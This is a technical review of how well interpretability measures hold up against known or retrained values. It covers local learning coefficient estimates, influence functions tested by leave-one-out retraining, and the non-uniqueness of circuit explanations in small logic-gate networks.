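Nobody can measure a volume in a billion dimensions directly. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, proposed estimating the exponent by wandering around the solution and recording how much the loss rises. Their sampler draws weights with a probability proportional to

exp(−nβLₙ(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²)

where Lₙ is the average loss on n training examples. The inverse temperature β sets how strongly the sampler prefers low loss, and the localisation strength γ sets how strongly it is pulled back to w*. The estimate is

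λ̂ = nβ × (average Lₙ over the samples − Lₙ(w*))

In practice the samples come from stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). Each step moves the weights a little way down the gradient of the loss on a small batch of data, pulls them slightly towards w*, and adds random noise.

The disc example shows why this works. With nβ = 100 and no pull, each weight has a variance of 1/200, so the average loss is 1/100 and the estimate is exactly 1. With a pull of strength γ, the estimate becomes 2nβ/(2nβ + γ). A weak pull of γ = 2 gives 0.99, but γ = 200 gives 0.5, even though the loss function is the same.

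Lau and colleagues describe how each setting can bias the result:

| Setting | If too low | If too high |
|---|---|---|
| Step size | The sampler spreads out too slowly, and the estimate is too low | Numerical errors make the estimate too high or infinite |
| Localisation strength | The sampler may drift to weights with a lower loss, and the estimate can turn negative | The pull drowns out the effect of the loss |
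| Chain length | Sampling stops before the average loss levels off, and the estimate is too low | No bias, only wasted compute |

They recommend a localisation strength between 1 and 10, and enough steps for the loss to level off. This advice comes largely from their experience with deep linear networks, where they could check the results against known answers.

### Tests against known values

The cross-shaped loss arises naturally in a linear network. If a network multiplies its input by x and then by y, and should always output zero, its loss is proportional to x²y². In 2024 Miki Aoyagi published a theorem that gives the learning coefficient of deep linear networks of any size. For two square layers of width d, it reduces to

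λ = r(2d − r)/2 + 3(d − r)²/8

plus 1/8 if d − r is odd. Here r is the rank of the map that the network has to learn, meaning the number of independent directions in its output. With d = 10, the network has 200 weights, and parameter counting always gives 100. The theorem gives 37.5 for a map of rank 0, 47 for rank 5 and 50 for rank 10. The complexity therefore depends on what the network learns as well as on its size.

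Lau and colleagues generated random linear networks with about a thousand to 100 million parameters, with 54 to 100 networks in each size class. Their estimates of the local learning coefficient closely matched the theoretical values, including when they trained the networks instead of starting from known solutions. They needed 10,000 to 50,000 sampling steps, discarded the first 90%, and had to choose a new step size as the networks grew.

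Furman and Lau (2024), in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, report the same kind of test, also up to 100 million parameters. The two papers share authors and methods, so they aren't independent confirmations. Furman and Lau also compared SGLD with a slower sampler that uses the full data set at every step. The two samplers gave almost identical estimates on a small nonlinear network with two hidden layers of 20 neurons. This shows that using small batches barely changed the estimate there. It doesn't show that either estimate was correct, because both were calculated with the same formula and nobody knows the true value for that network.

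The linear tests also have a gap, which Furman and Lau acknowledge. Aoyagi's theorem gives the lowest LLC among the best solutions, but the tests estimated the LLC at a randomly chosen one. The theoretical value was therefore only a lower bound, as Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025) point out in *From Global to Local*, so an estimate that matched it could have been too low.

Their benchmark closes this gap in two ways. First, they deliberately construct the most degenerate solutions, so that Aoyagi's formula gives the right answer for networks of up to 100 million parameters. Second, they compute exact values for generic solutions, which are usually less degenerate. To do this, they record the rank of every product of consecutive layers, then solve a series of integer optimisation problems to find the largest compatible patterns of ranks. The number of such patterns grows so fast that this second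 method works only up to about 10,000 parameters.

Hitchcock and Hoogland tested five samplers. Each had an average error near zero at some step sizes, but plain SGLD often broke down numerically at those step sizes. RMSPropSGLD and AdamSGLD, which adapt the step size for each weight, were accurate over a wider range. They were also better at ranking larger networks by their true LLC, which matters because many studies use only relative values.

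The errors also depended on the kind of solution. SGLD was accurate at generic solutions but underestimated the LLC at the most degenerate ones. The two adaptive samplers systematically overestimated the LLC at generic solutions, much more than at the most degenerate ones, and Hitchcock and Hoogland have no explanation for this. If a model moves from one kind of solution to the other during training, the estimated LLC could therefore change partly because the sampler's error changes, even if the settings stay the same.

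The benchmark shows that estimates can be accurate in one family of networks, but they may not be as accurate elsewhere, because tests on linear networks never include a kind of degeneracy that other models can have. In deep linear networks, the LLC is always half the number of directions that lead away from the set of best solutions, but in other models it can be lower. For example, the loss x²y⁴ is zero along both axes, so only one direction leads away from the best solutions at a typical point, but its LLC at the origin is 1/4 instead of 1/2.

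The other reason is that nobody can explain why the samplers work as well as they do. Existing proofs that SGLD converges assume that the gradient doesn't grow too fast far from the solution. Hitchcock and Hoogland prove that linear networks with two or more layers break this assumption. Without an explanation for the samplers' success in linear networks, we have no theoretical basis for predicting which other networks they should work on.

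Exact learning coefficients for transformers don't seem close. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) notes that finding a learning coefficient generally takes mathematics specific to the model, and *Symmetries and Singularities* (2026) leaves extending its analysis to a full transformer for future work.

### Training stages in small transformers

Without exact values, researchers have to check LLC estimates in transformers against other measurements. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) compared the estimates with what models learn at different points in training. They studied a language model of about 3 million parameters and a transformer of about 50,000 that learned to solve linear regression problems from examples in its input. They estimated the LLC throughout training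 and used the plateaus in its curve to divide training into stages.

The language model's training had five stages. The model first learned which tokens tend to follow each other, then longer common phrases. In the third and fourth stages it formed the attention heads of an induction circuit, which continues a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. The regression model first learned the best answer that ignores the examples, then learned to use the examples, and later specialised in the kinds of problem it had seen in training. Hoogland and colleagues found similar stages when they repeated the training with other random seeds.

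The comparison measures are fairly independent of the LLC, because scores for predicting common phrases or for the attention patterns of particular heads involve no sampling of weights. General training progress also explains the plateaus poorly, since the estimated LLC falls during some stages. In the regression model, standard measures of curvature did not show the same clear boundaries.

The weakness is that the stages are matched to other changes only by timing. Hoogland and colleagues set the stage boundaries first, then looked for changes in behaviour and structure that coincided with them. A model changes in many ways during training, so a search through enough measurements will probably find something that changes in each stage. They claim a match for most stages and call the evidence preliminary. A stricter test would fix the list of behaviours in advance and check whether the plateaus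 predict when those behaviours appear in new models.

The meaning of LLC estimates is also unclear between plateaus, because the LLC is defined only at a local minimum and a model in the middle of training is usually not at one. Hoogland and colleagues got stable estimates by using a strong enough pull towards the current weights. But a stable estimate can still be wrong, and a strong pull can lower it, as in the disc example.

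### Compressibility in Pythia models

Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, tested much larger models, from 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. All belong to Pythia, a family of open language models with published checkpoints. The idea is that if many nearby weights work almost equally well, rounding the weights should do little damage. To keep the rise in loss below ε, a model with d weights should need about

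(λ/d) × log₂(1/ε)

bits per weight. Urdshals and colleagues rounded the weights to fewer and fewer allowed values until the loss had risen by 0.5, and compared the number of values needed at that point with the estimated LLC. Within each model, the points for a range of checkpoints lay close to a straight line, with an R² of at least 0.98. They left the other checkpoints out of the fits.

They call this an independent check on the estimates, and it is independent in that rounding doesn't use a sampler and the two measurements could have disagreed. But both procedures disturb the weights and record how much the loss rises. In the terms of the multitrait-multimethod matrix, their agreement is therefore closer to reliability than to validity. It supports the claim that the estimates reflect how sensitive the loss is to changes in the weights, but a simpler measure of sensitivity might have fitted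 the rounding results equally well.

Agreement was weaker for other kinds of compression. When Urdshals and colleagues replaced weight matrices with simpler approximations, less compressible checkpoints mostly had higher LLCs, but the relationship flattened late in the training of the largest model. Adding noise in proportion to each weight gave the expected pattern, while adding the same amount of noise to every weight gave a more complicated one. The results from removing attention heads were too irregular to compare with the LLC.

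Training progress is a more serious confounder here than in the study of stages. In most of the Pythia models, the estimated LLC rises smoothly through training, and the models also become harder to compress. Urdshals and colleagues note that compressibility and the LLC follow similar curves when plotted against the training step. Two quantities that rise together can fit a straight line well even if they are otherwise unrelated. A more convincing test would compare models that have trained for the same time and reached the same loss but differ in LLC.

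The straight-line fits don't confirm the formula either. The formula predicts that the number of bits, which is the logarithm of the number of allowed values, rises in proportion to the LLC, but the fits use the number of allowed values itself. Both relationships can look straight over a narrow range, so the data may not be enough to distinguish them.

The size of the estimates is more worrying, because they are only in the hundreds even for models with billions of parameters. With ε = 0.5, the formula would give the largest model less than a millionth of a bit per weight, while rounding each weight to one of two values already takes one bit. This isn't a fair test of the theory, since the formula holds only for small ε and leaves out constants. Still, Urdshals and colleagues list the unrealistic values as a serious problem.

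### What the theory supports

The case for trusting the LLC rests on more than these correlations. The measure comes from singular learning theory, developed by the statistician Sumio Watanabe, which describes how Bayesian inference behaves in models with degenerate solutions. With n data points, inference favours the solution for which

nL + λ log n

is lowest. Suppose one solution has a loss of 0.10 and an LLC of 20, and another has a loss of 0.09 and an LLC of 50. With 10,000 data points, the totals are about 1,184 and 1,361, so the simpler solution wins. With 100,000, they are about 10,230 and 9,576, and the more complex one wins. This switch is the model for the training stages that Hoogland and colleagues looked for. Among solutions with equal loss, the one with the lowest LLC wins, which *Patterning* (2026) calls internal model selection.

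Defenders say this makes the LLC better than an arbitrary score that happens to correlate with something. As defined, the LLC also stays the same under smooth changes in how the weights are written down, such as doubling one layer's weights and halving the next layer's. Many measures of curvature do change, even though the network computes the same function. Furman and Lau confirmed that LLC estimates also stayed the same in small networks, provided that the sampler adjusted its steps to the new scale.

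The theory behind the local learning coefficient (LLC) concerns Bayesian inference, while researchers train language models by gradient descent. Lau and colleagues suspect that gradient descent also favours a low LLC, and they have some evidence. In an image classifier, they found that settings thought to push training towards simpler solutions, such as a higher learning rate, led to lower LLC estimates and higher test accuracy. However, they couldn't check these estimates against true values.

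A low LLC also need not mean that a solution is simple in the ordinary sense. Lau and colleagues show this in reply to a criticism by Joar Skalse. Their example is a model with one weight w between 0 and 1:

f(x) = w⁸f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸)f₂(x)

Here f₁ returns its input unchanged and f₂ looks up random answers in a table. The LLC is 1/2 for f₁ and only 1/16 for f₂, because small changes in w have almost no effect near 0, where the model computes f₂. By this measure the random table is the simpler solution. Lau and colleagues regard the example as contrived, since the weights of a real network do more than blend two ready-made functions. But it shows that the LLC measures complexity relative to a particular model, so even a perfect estimate would not show that a network had found a simple algorithm.

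### Dependence on the sampler

Sceptics can accept the theory and still doubt that the estimates in transformers measure the quantity it describes. In theory, the choice of inverse temperature should cancel out. Urdshals and colleagues report that in practice it changes the estimates, and that the value recommended by theory is too small for stable results in their models. They instead used nβ = 30 with a localisation strength of 300. If the loss is bowl-shaped and the sampler works perfectly, a direction in which the loss has second derivative μ then contributes

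½ × μ/(μ + 10)

to the estimate. Without the pull, it would contribute ½. A direction with μ = 0.1 therefore counts for about 0.005, a hundredth of its proper value. If most directions in a language model are this gently curved, that alone could explain why the estimates are so low.

Urdshals and colleagues also used short chains, with 100 or 200 steps each, compared with 50,000 in Hitchcock and Hoogland's linear networks. Short chains tend to give low estimates, but the two studies used different step sizes, so the number of steps alone doesn't show how far the sampler moved. Even with so few steps, one estimate for the largest model took about 3.5 hours on a high-end chip.

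Urdshals and colleagues respond by using the same settings throughout a model's training and interpreting only the changes in the estimated coefficient. This is reasonable if the error stays roughly constant, but in the linear benchmark the error can vary with the degeneracy of the solution. The approach also doesn't help compare models of different sizes, because the step size ranged from 10⁻³ for the smallest to 3 × 10⁻⁶ for the largest.

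Hitchcock and Hoogland checked whether their findings about samplers carried over to a small language model with four attention layers. RMSPropSGLD gave consistent curves during training and failed visibly when the step size was too large, while SGLD could return plausible but wrong values without warning. This is a good reason to prefer RMSPropSGLD, but the test could only measure stability, not accuracy, because the true values were unknown. Bayesian influence functions also depend on this kind of sampler.

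Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, found a more basic problem in Pythia-1B, where neither standard nor stronger localisation gave the LLC of the trained model. With standard localisation, the sampler moved each weight by several times its own size and changed the model's predictions, so it was no longer exploring the neighbourhood of the trained solution. When the pull toward the trained weights was strong enough to preserve the predictions, the result depended only on that pull.

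Ji and colleagues therefore restricted their samples to a region where the predictions barely changed, and calculated separately how much of each estimate came from ordinary curvature. They compared the results with a bracket-matching circuit they had identified by intervening on the model's components. This is a better comparison than compressibility because the evidence for the circuit doesn't come from sampling weights. They measured all 144 attention heads and MLPs at 154 checkpoints.

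Changes in a component's total curvature between neighbouring checkpoints tracked changes in its causal effect, with a median partial rank correlation of 0.51. Using changes instead of levels removes the steady rise that weakens the Pythia compression results, but much of the remaining agreement was a trend shared across the whole model. Total curvature also differs from the LLC because it depends on how steep each direction is, as well as how many directions the data constrain. A count of constrained directions, which is closer to the LLC, did detect differences between components. It tracked changes in causal effect across components overall, but not the growth of a component that was already part of the circuit.

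## Do influence estimates predict what retraining shows?

Researchers can check influence estimates more directly than LLC estimates, because they can retrain a small language model without some of its data and see what changes.

### From retraining to a formula

The exact value is the leave-one-out effect, which is how much an output changes when the model is retrained without one training example. The output is usually the loss on a query, such as a test sentence. An influence function replaces the removal with a very small change in the example's weight. Koh and Liang adapted influence functions from robust statistics to deep learning in 2017.

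Suppose z gets a small extra weight ε, so that training minimises

(1/n) Σ L(zᵢ, θ) + ε L(z, θ)

where θ stands for the model's weights and L for the loss on one example. At the minimum, the gradient of this sum is zero. When ε changes, the minimum has to move in such a way that the gradient stays zero, which requires

H (dθ/dε) + ∇L(z, θ) = 0

Here H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives that describes how the average loss curves. Solving for dθ/dε gives −H⁻¹∇L(z, θ). Removing the example means setting ε to −1/n. If the weights moved in a straight line all the way there, the loss on a query q would change by

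(1/n) ∇L(q, θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

The mean of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 provides a simple test of this approximation. The mean is 4, the value of m that minimises the average of ½(m − x)². Removing the 10 lowers the mean to 2.5, so the exact change is −1.5. At m = 4, the gradient for the 10 is 4 − 10 = −6 and the curvature is 1, so the influence estimate is −6/5, or −1.2. The estimate is too small in magnitude because the formula still includes the curvature from the removed number, and dividing by four instead of five gives the exact change.

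*Rescaled Influence Functions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) makes this correction for each example. In models such as logistic regression, it divides the estimate by 1 − h, where h is the example's leverage, roughly its share of the curvature. For the 10, h is 1/5, so the corrected estimate is −1.2/0.8, which is exactly −1.5.

Rubinstein and Hopkins tested the correction on logistic regression, where the loss has a single minimum that refitting always reaches. On five data sets of images, text and sound, they removed between 0.1% and 5% of the training examples, refitted the model and compared the changes with the estimates. Ordinary influence functions usually underestimated the changes, while the rescaled ones came close in almost every case. The underestimates often matter little, because they still rank the examples correctly if all have a similar h. But when the task was to classify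 cats and dogs, ordinary influence functions also put the removed groups in the wrong order.

Rescaled estimates can still be wrong when several points are removed, because they add up the effects of removing each point alone. Removing both 4 and 10 lowers the mean by 2, but the rescaled estimates are 0 and −1.5, which add up to −1.5. Removing the 4 has no effect while the mean is 4, but it lowers the mean once the 10 is gone. Rubinstein and Hopkins expect logistic regression to be a good model of high-dimensional machine learning in general, but they did not test the method on retrained neural networks.

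### What goes wrong in a neural network

The derivation assumes that training has reached a minimum and that H is invertible. Large networks usually break both assumptions. Researchers tend to stop training before the loss reaches a minimum, so the gradient isn't zero. The loss is also flat in some directions and curves downwards in others. Because the formula divides by the curvature, it multiplies the gradients by 1,000 in a direction with curvature 0.001, and it is undefined if any direction is completely flat.

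The usual remedy is damping, which adds a constant γ to the curvature in every direction. Researchers also have to approximate the Hessian H, because it has 10¹⁶ entries for a model with 100 million weights. K-FAC and its refinement EK-FAC do this one layer at a time, using two much smaller matrices per layer.

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, cite an argument by Bae and colleagues (2022) that such remedies move the estimate away from leave-one-out retraining. Damping, for example, is equivalent to adding a penalty for moving away from the trained weights, as Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*. A damped estimate therefore approximates a different experiment, in which researchers start from the trained model, remove the example and let the weights adjust while the penalty keeps them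 close to their trained values.

In the example of the mean, γ = 1 doubles the curvature and halves the estimate to −0.6. In the actual experiment with the spring, the mean moves by −0.67. The damped estimate is close to that, but far from the −1.5 that retraining gives. So an influence function can approximate the spring experiment well and still be wrong about retraining. The spring experiment may even be more useful to somebody who wants to know how to adjust an existing model, but it doesn't support claims about what a model would have learned without the document.

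Some researchers have responded by tracing an example's effect through the steps of training. These methods come closer to the results of leave-one-out retraining, but they need checkpoints from the training run. Sindlinger and colleagues left them out of their comparison because they scale poorly to many queries. Other researchers have responded by changing what counts as the exact value.

### Retraining is noisy too

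Retraining gives a different result with each random seed, and the effect of a single document is usually much smaller than this variation. Suppose removing a document raises the loss on a query by 0.001, and the loss has a standard deviation of 0.01 between runs. To estimate the effect with a standard error of half its size, researchers would need about 800 runs with the document and 800 without it. Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025) therefore proposed that influence estimates should predict how the distribution of trained models changes. The simplest version of this target is the average change over many runs.

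The linear datamodeling score (LDS) avoids the problem by using larger changes to the data. Researchers retrain the model on many random subsets, each containing perhaps half of the examples. For each subset, they predict the loss on a query by adding up the influence scores of the subset's examples. The LDS is the rank correlation between predicted and actual losses across the subsets, averaged over queries.

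The LDS tests only the order of the predictions, not their size. In the earlier example, adding up the influence estimates ranks subsets of three numbers perfectly by their mean, so the LDS is 1 even though the estimate for the 10 is 20% too small. A high LDS is also weak evidence that the estimate for any one document is accurate, because errors can cancel out in a sum over thousands of documents.

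Noise in the retrained losses limits how high the LDS can go. If only a quarter of the variance in those losses comes from the choice of data, even a perfect prediction of the average effect will correlate with them at only about 0.5. A low LDS may therefore mean that the influence scores are poor, that the retrained losses are noisy, or both.

### Bayesian influence functions

Kreer and colleagues avoid inverting H altogether. They sample weights around the trained ones, with the same kind of sampler that researchers use for the LLC, and record the losses on the training example and on the query. The influence is the negative covariance of the two:

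BIF(z, q) = −Cov(L(z, w), L(q, w))

If the two losses rise and fall together, giving the training example more weight should lower the loss on the query. When the output is the mean of the five numbers, this method also predicts a change of −1.2 from removing the 10. In a neural network, the sampler needs a pull towards the trained weights, which acts like damping, so the objection about the spring also applies to the Bayesian version.

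The retraining evidence for the Bayesian influence estimates is mixed. Kreer and colleagues retrained a small image classifier, with about two million weights, on 100 random subsets and repeated the experiment with five seeds. The Bayesian estimates did about as well as EK-FAC, slightly better with little data and slightly worse with more. However, the retrained classifiers don't provide quite the right exact value for comparison, because they went through their data only once, while the classifier used to compute the influence scores went through its data eight times.

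The methods scored similarly within each seed, but their scores varied substantially between seeds. Kreer and colleagues conclude that either the LDS is an unreliable measure or influence functions in general miss the true effect of individual examples. Agreement between the Bayesian method and EK-FAC doesn't show which explanation is right, since both methods start from the same trained model.

The results were worse for a language model. Kreer and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-14M on 100 random halves of a set of Wikipedia texts. EK-FAC had an LDS of 0.22, and the Bayesian method reached only 0.11, even after a wide search over sampler settings. A simple comparison of gradients scored 0.20, so correcting for curvature, which makes influence functions so hard to compute, added very little here. These numbers aren't directly comparable with every other published LDS, because the formula in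 the paper ranks the queries within each subset instead of the subsets for each query, so the score also depends on predicting which queries are hard.

For larger models, even this kind of check takes too much compute. Heo, Rosser and Kim (2026), in *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection*, developed a way to store gradients in far less space. On models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, they judged this method by how well its rankings agreed with EK-FAC's. They justify this with results from GPT-2, which they could retrain and where compressed estimates that agreed better with EK-FAC also had a higher LDS. The rank correlation was 0.84 when they compared whole rankings and 0.95 when they focused on the top 20 examples.

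This is a reasonable way to choose between compressed versions of a gradient, but it gives no evidence that EK-FAC predicts retraining in a model with 32 billion parameters. A method that improved on EK-FAC would also score worse for disagreeing with it.

### Taking a construction out of the corpus

Sindlinger and colleagues tested whether influence functions could find the sentences in ordinary text that taught a model a particular grammatical construction or fact. They removed every sentence they could find that contained it, then trained one model on the full corpus and another on the reduced one. If only the first model learned the construction or fact, it had presumably done so from the removed sentences. They then checked whether influence scores for the first model pointed to those sentences.

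They trained GPT-2-type models from scratch on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens. The grammar items were pairs such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself", and a model passed an item if it gave the correct sentence the higher probability. For facts, it had to rank the right answer first in three phrasings. The main analysis covered only the items that the full model got right and the reduced model got wrong.

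For each of these items, they ranked about five million sentences by influence contrast, meaning the influence on the correct sentence minus the influence on the incorrect one. They tried three methods: K-FAC, a plain comparison of gradients, and TrackStar, which estimates curvature from compressed gradients. Recovery is the share of the ten highest-ranked sentences that contained the construction or fact. These are the results for the largest grammar model and for two models tested on facts:

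| Property | Accuracy, full corpus | Accuracy, reduced corpus | Items analysed | Best recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers after "there" ("There are few cars") | 98.1% | 91.3% | 69 | 86% |
| Words such as "anymore" that need a negative or similar context | 86.0% | 54.0% | 33 | 51% |
| Word order in questions ("Which girls ran?") | 58.7% | 44.5% | 191 | 50% |
| Reflexives ("The boy hurt himself") | 75.0% | 49.9% | 354 | 30% |
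| Facts, general corpus | 18.8% | 15.1% | 52 | 35% |
| Facts, Wikipedia | 20.5% | 17.3% | 261 | 26% |

K-FAC did best on all four constructions and TrackStar on facts. These rates are far above chance, particularly for facts, since very few sentences mention both France and Paris. But the search for facts was easier than it would be in practice, because the pool contained all the removed sentences for the fact in question but only about 3% of the rest of the corpus.

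The retraining check is convincing for reflexives and for words like "anymore", where accuracy fell to about chance. It is weak for facts. In the general corpus, 52 facts went from right to wrong after the removal, but 30 others went from wrong to right. Sindlinger and colleagues explain the 30 by interference between facts. For example, removing sentences about Warsaw may make the model less likely to name it instead of Prague as the Czech capital. But each model had only one training run, so some of these changes are probably noise. If chance alone accounted for the 30 and caused as many losses as gains, more than half of the 52 facts would not have depended on the removed sentences, and no influence method could be expected to trace them to those sentences.

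The word-matching baseline was BM25, a standard search formula that scores texts by the words they share with a query. It recovered the reflexive sentences perfectly, while the best influence method recovered 30%. This is partly because Sindlinger and colleagues used a list of words such as "himself" to find the sentences to remove, after a more grammatical filter missed too many. The two sentences in a test pair differ only in such a word, so searching for that word repeats how the removed sentences were selected. BM25 did about as well as the best influence method on word order and worse on everything else.

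The filters for the other constructions also made mistakes. In a hand-checked sample for word order, 38% of the sentences the filter picked out didn't contain the construction, and the filter missed 38% of the sentences that did. Filter errors may therefore explain some of the apparent failures of recovery.

A stricter test, of discriminant validity, is whether influence scores distinguish items that depended on the removed sentences from items that didn't. A method that only measures similarity would find the removed sentences in both cases. Recovery was nearly always higher for the dependent items, but the difference was small for reflexives and word order, so the scores for these two constructions may largely reflect resemblance to the query.

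The influence contrast also requires a matching incorrect sentence, which researchers don't normally have. Without one, recovery stayed about the same for facts, word order and quantifiers, but fell considerably for reflexives and words like "anymore".

### What counts as relevant?

Many of the sentences that did not contain the target were still related to it. For "the boy hurt himself", a sentence such as "the boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn that the pronoun must match "boy". With K-FAC and the Wikipedia model, 66% of the top sentences for facts mentioned only one of the two entities, such as Paris without France, and 19% mentioned both.

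Sindlinger and colleagues regard most of these sentences as indirectly relevant and conclude that, on average, influence functions find relevant examples. This is plausible, but it changes what they are measuring. The leave-one-out effect measures how removing a sentence changes the model's behaviour, not whether the sentence displays a particular property. A sentence about the weather in Paris doesn't state that Paris is the capital of France, but it could still make "Paris" a more likely answer to any question about a city. A researcher looking for the source of a fact would call that sentence a false positive, but one predicting the effect of deleting it would not.

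For less common entities, Sindlinger and colleagues also removed sentences that mentioned only one of the two entities, so their removal was part of the change to the reduced model. But when they scored recovery, they counted these same sentences as misses.

Only more retraining can show which related sentences matter. In a parallel study that Sindlinger and colleagues cite, Dai and colleagues (2026) removed influential sentences that their grammar filters had not matched. Accuracy fell further than when they removed the same number at random, so at least some indirect evidence contributes to accuracy. The sentences about single entities have not been tested this way, and some of them look like artifacts of the method. About 22% of the top sentences for facts were fragments without a finite verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues suspect that this happens because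 the method scales all gradients to the same length, which gives a single name more weight in a very short text.

### Changing one property of the corpus at a time

In their October benchmark, described in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a four-billion-parameter model on made-up facts, such as a rule that a certain function always returns the same value. They invented the facts to avoid uncertainty about where each one came from. They varied the number of documents per fact, the number of facts, and whether the corpus also contained distractors, which are documents worded like the query but about something else.

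The number of facts made little difference, but when the number of documents per fact rose from one to 50, the share of correct documents that EK-FAC found fell from 0.70 to 0.45. The share that TRAK found, using compressed gradients, fell from about 0.9 to below 0.1, and distractors brought it close to zero. BM25 did well throughout because the invented names appeared in both the queries and the correct documents.

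Part of the decline could come from how influence is defined, though Yu and colleagues treat it as a failure of the estimates. When 50 documents teach the same fact, each has an exact effect close to zero, like the duplicated document in the first section, so even a perfect estimate might not rank them at the top.

They trace much of the problem to the loss function. If a model predicts a token with probability p, the gradient of the usual loss is 1 − p times the gradient of the negative log-odds. A token that the model predicts with 99% confidence therefore gets only a hundredth of the weight it would get with log-odds, even if it is the word that states the fact. When they switched to log-odds and counted only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document, the share of right documents found rose by 35 to 72 percentage points, depending on the method.

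The invented facts alone don't show that the new scores predict retraining better. Yu and colleagues tested this on an existing benchmark of real facts by removing the highest-ranked documents and retraining. When they removed the most documents, accuracy fell by 8% using TRAK's original scores and by 40% using log-odds. For EK-FAC, the drop grew from 30% to 46% with both changes.

This is good evidence that the new scores find sets of documents that matter. It is also awkward for the theory, because the influence formula requires the gradient of the loss the model was trained on, and the log-odds version uses a different one. The change may help because the formula uses only the finished model. A document from which the model learned a fact early in training may have almost no gradient left at the end because the model learned the fact so well.

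## Does a fully enumerable network have one correct explanation?

A proxy that matches the exact value is useful only if that value identifies what researchers want to know. In interpretability, they often want an explanation of which algorithm a network runs and which of its parts run it. If a network is small enough for a computer to try every candidate explanation, researchers can check whether only one gets a perfect score.

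In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) ran this check on tiny networks trained to compute logic gates and nearly always found many perfect explanations.

### Two scores for an explanation

Méloux and colleagues treat an explanation as an algorithm made of logic gates, together with a mapping that assigns the gates to neurons. Researchers can look for either part first, and each order has its own score.

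Researchers who start with the location look for a circuit that does the network's job by itself. They score it by its circuit error, the share of inputs on which the circuit and the network disagree:

circuit error = 1 − (inputs with the same output) / (all inputs)

An interpretation of the circuit assigns each neuron a logic gate and a threshold that separates activations counted as 0 from those counted as 1. It is consistent if every neuron's value follows from the values of the neurons that feed it.

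Researchers who start with an algorithm look for neurons that hold its intermediate values, and score the match by interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). Suppose the algorithm computes XOR as "A or B, but not both", and researchers think a certain neuron holds "A or B". They take that neuron's activation from a run on A=0, B=1 and insert it into a run on A=0, B=0. In the algorithm, changing "A or B" from 0 to 1 here changes the output from 0 to 1, so the network's output should change too. IIA is the share of such swaps in which the network and the algorithm give the same output. Two binary inputs allow only 16 swaps, so researchers can test them all and compute IIA exactly.

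### Forty-five thousand explanations of XOR

One of the networks had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR perfectly. Méloux and colleagues found 85 perfect circuits in it, with an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each, or about 45,500 in total. Starting from two candidate algorithms, they found 159 mappings with perfect IIA, some for each algorithm.

Some of these explanations conflict less than the totals suggest. The paper's appendix lists 24 interpretations of one circuit from another XOR network. In this circuit, one neuron's activation is highest when both inputs are 0 and lowest when both are 1. The neuron computes "not both" with a threshold just below zero and "neither" with a threshold of 0.32. Both readings are consistent because the neuron roughly counts the 1s in the input, which a two-valued gate can't express.

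Other explanations differ only in their labels. In the same network, four of 56 possible formulas for XOR had perfect mappings, with 12 mappings in total. The four formulas form two pairs, and swapping some 0s and 1s turns one formula in each pair into the other. For example, "A or B, and not both" is the same as "not (both or neither)", and the two formulas map to the same neurons. Merging the pairs leaves six mappings, which still differ in location, since some place "A or B" in one neuron and some in another.

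The number of explanations also depends on the network and its training:

| Change | Interpretations of perfect circuits | Mappings with perfect IIA |
|---|---|---|
| Two to five neurons per hidden layer | Median rises from 38 to 910,000 | Median rises from 8 to 3,700 |
| One to four gates learned in parallel | Fewer | Fewer |
| Noise added to the training inputs | Average rises from 107,000 to 285,000 | Average stays at about 10 |

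The average of about 10 mappings is for networks with three neurons per hidden layer, so the XOR network with 159 was unusual.

The number of perfect explanations grows with network size partly because larger networks have more candidates. The XOR network has 18 connections, which gives 262,144 possible sets of connections. A network with five neurons per hidden layer has 40 connections and about a trillion sets. The number of perfect explanations can therefore rise even if a smaller share of the candidates passes. But among the networks with at least one explanation, fewer than 2% had exactly one perfect mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation.

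The decrease from learning several gates gives some hope for language models, which have to use the same neurons for many tasks, but Méloux and colleagues saw no significant further decrease beyond four gates. They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s and found 3,209 perfect circuits in its last few layers. Any circuit that works in the earlier layers can continue into any of these, so the whole network has at least 3,209 perfect circuits if it has one. A larger network can therefore have this problem because a small part of it does, but the part they searched again had only three neurons per layer.

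Language models provide more direct evidence. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tests every subset of selected groups of neurons in pretrained models from three families. Alternative circuits were common when a model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high.

### Mappings that do the computing

Networks may spread one variable over many neurons, so researchers often transform a layer's activations before swapping them, usually with only linear transformations such as rotations. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) showed that without this limit, perfect IIA is almost no evidence that a network uses a particular algorithm. They proved that, under certain assumptions, any algorithm for a task can then be aligned perfectly with any network that solves it.

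The theorem assumes that the possible inputs are countable, as texts are, and that every layer keeps different inputs distinct. It also assumes that each layer has some activation that leads to each possible output, and that the network has enough neurons in the right order to host the algorithm's steps. Because each input has a distinct activation, a flexible enough transformation can identify the input, compute the value of the algorithm's variable, and write it into a chosen place. After a swap, the reverse transformation can produce an activation that leads to the output the algorithm requires. The transformation can therefore do the algorithm's computation as long as the network preserves the input.

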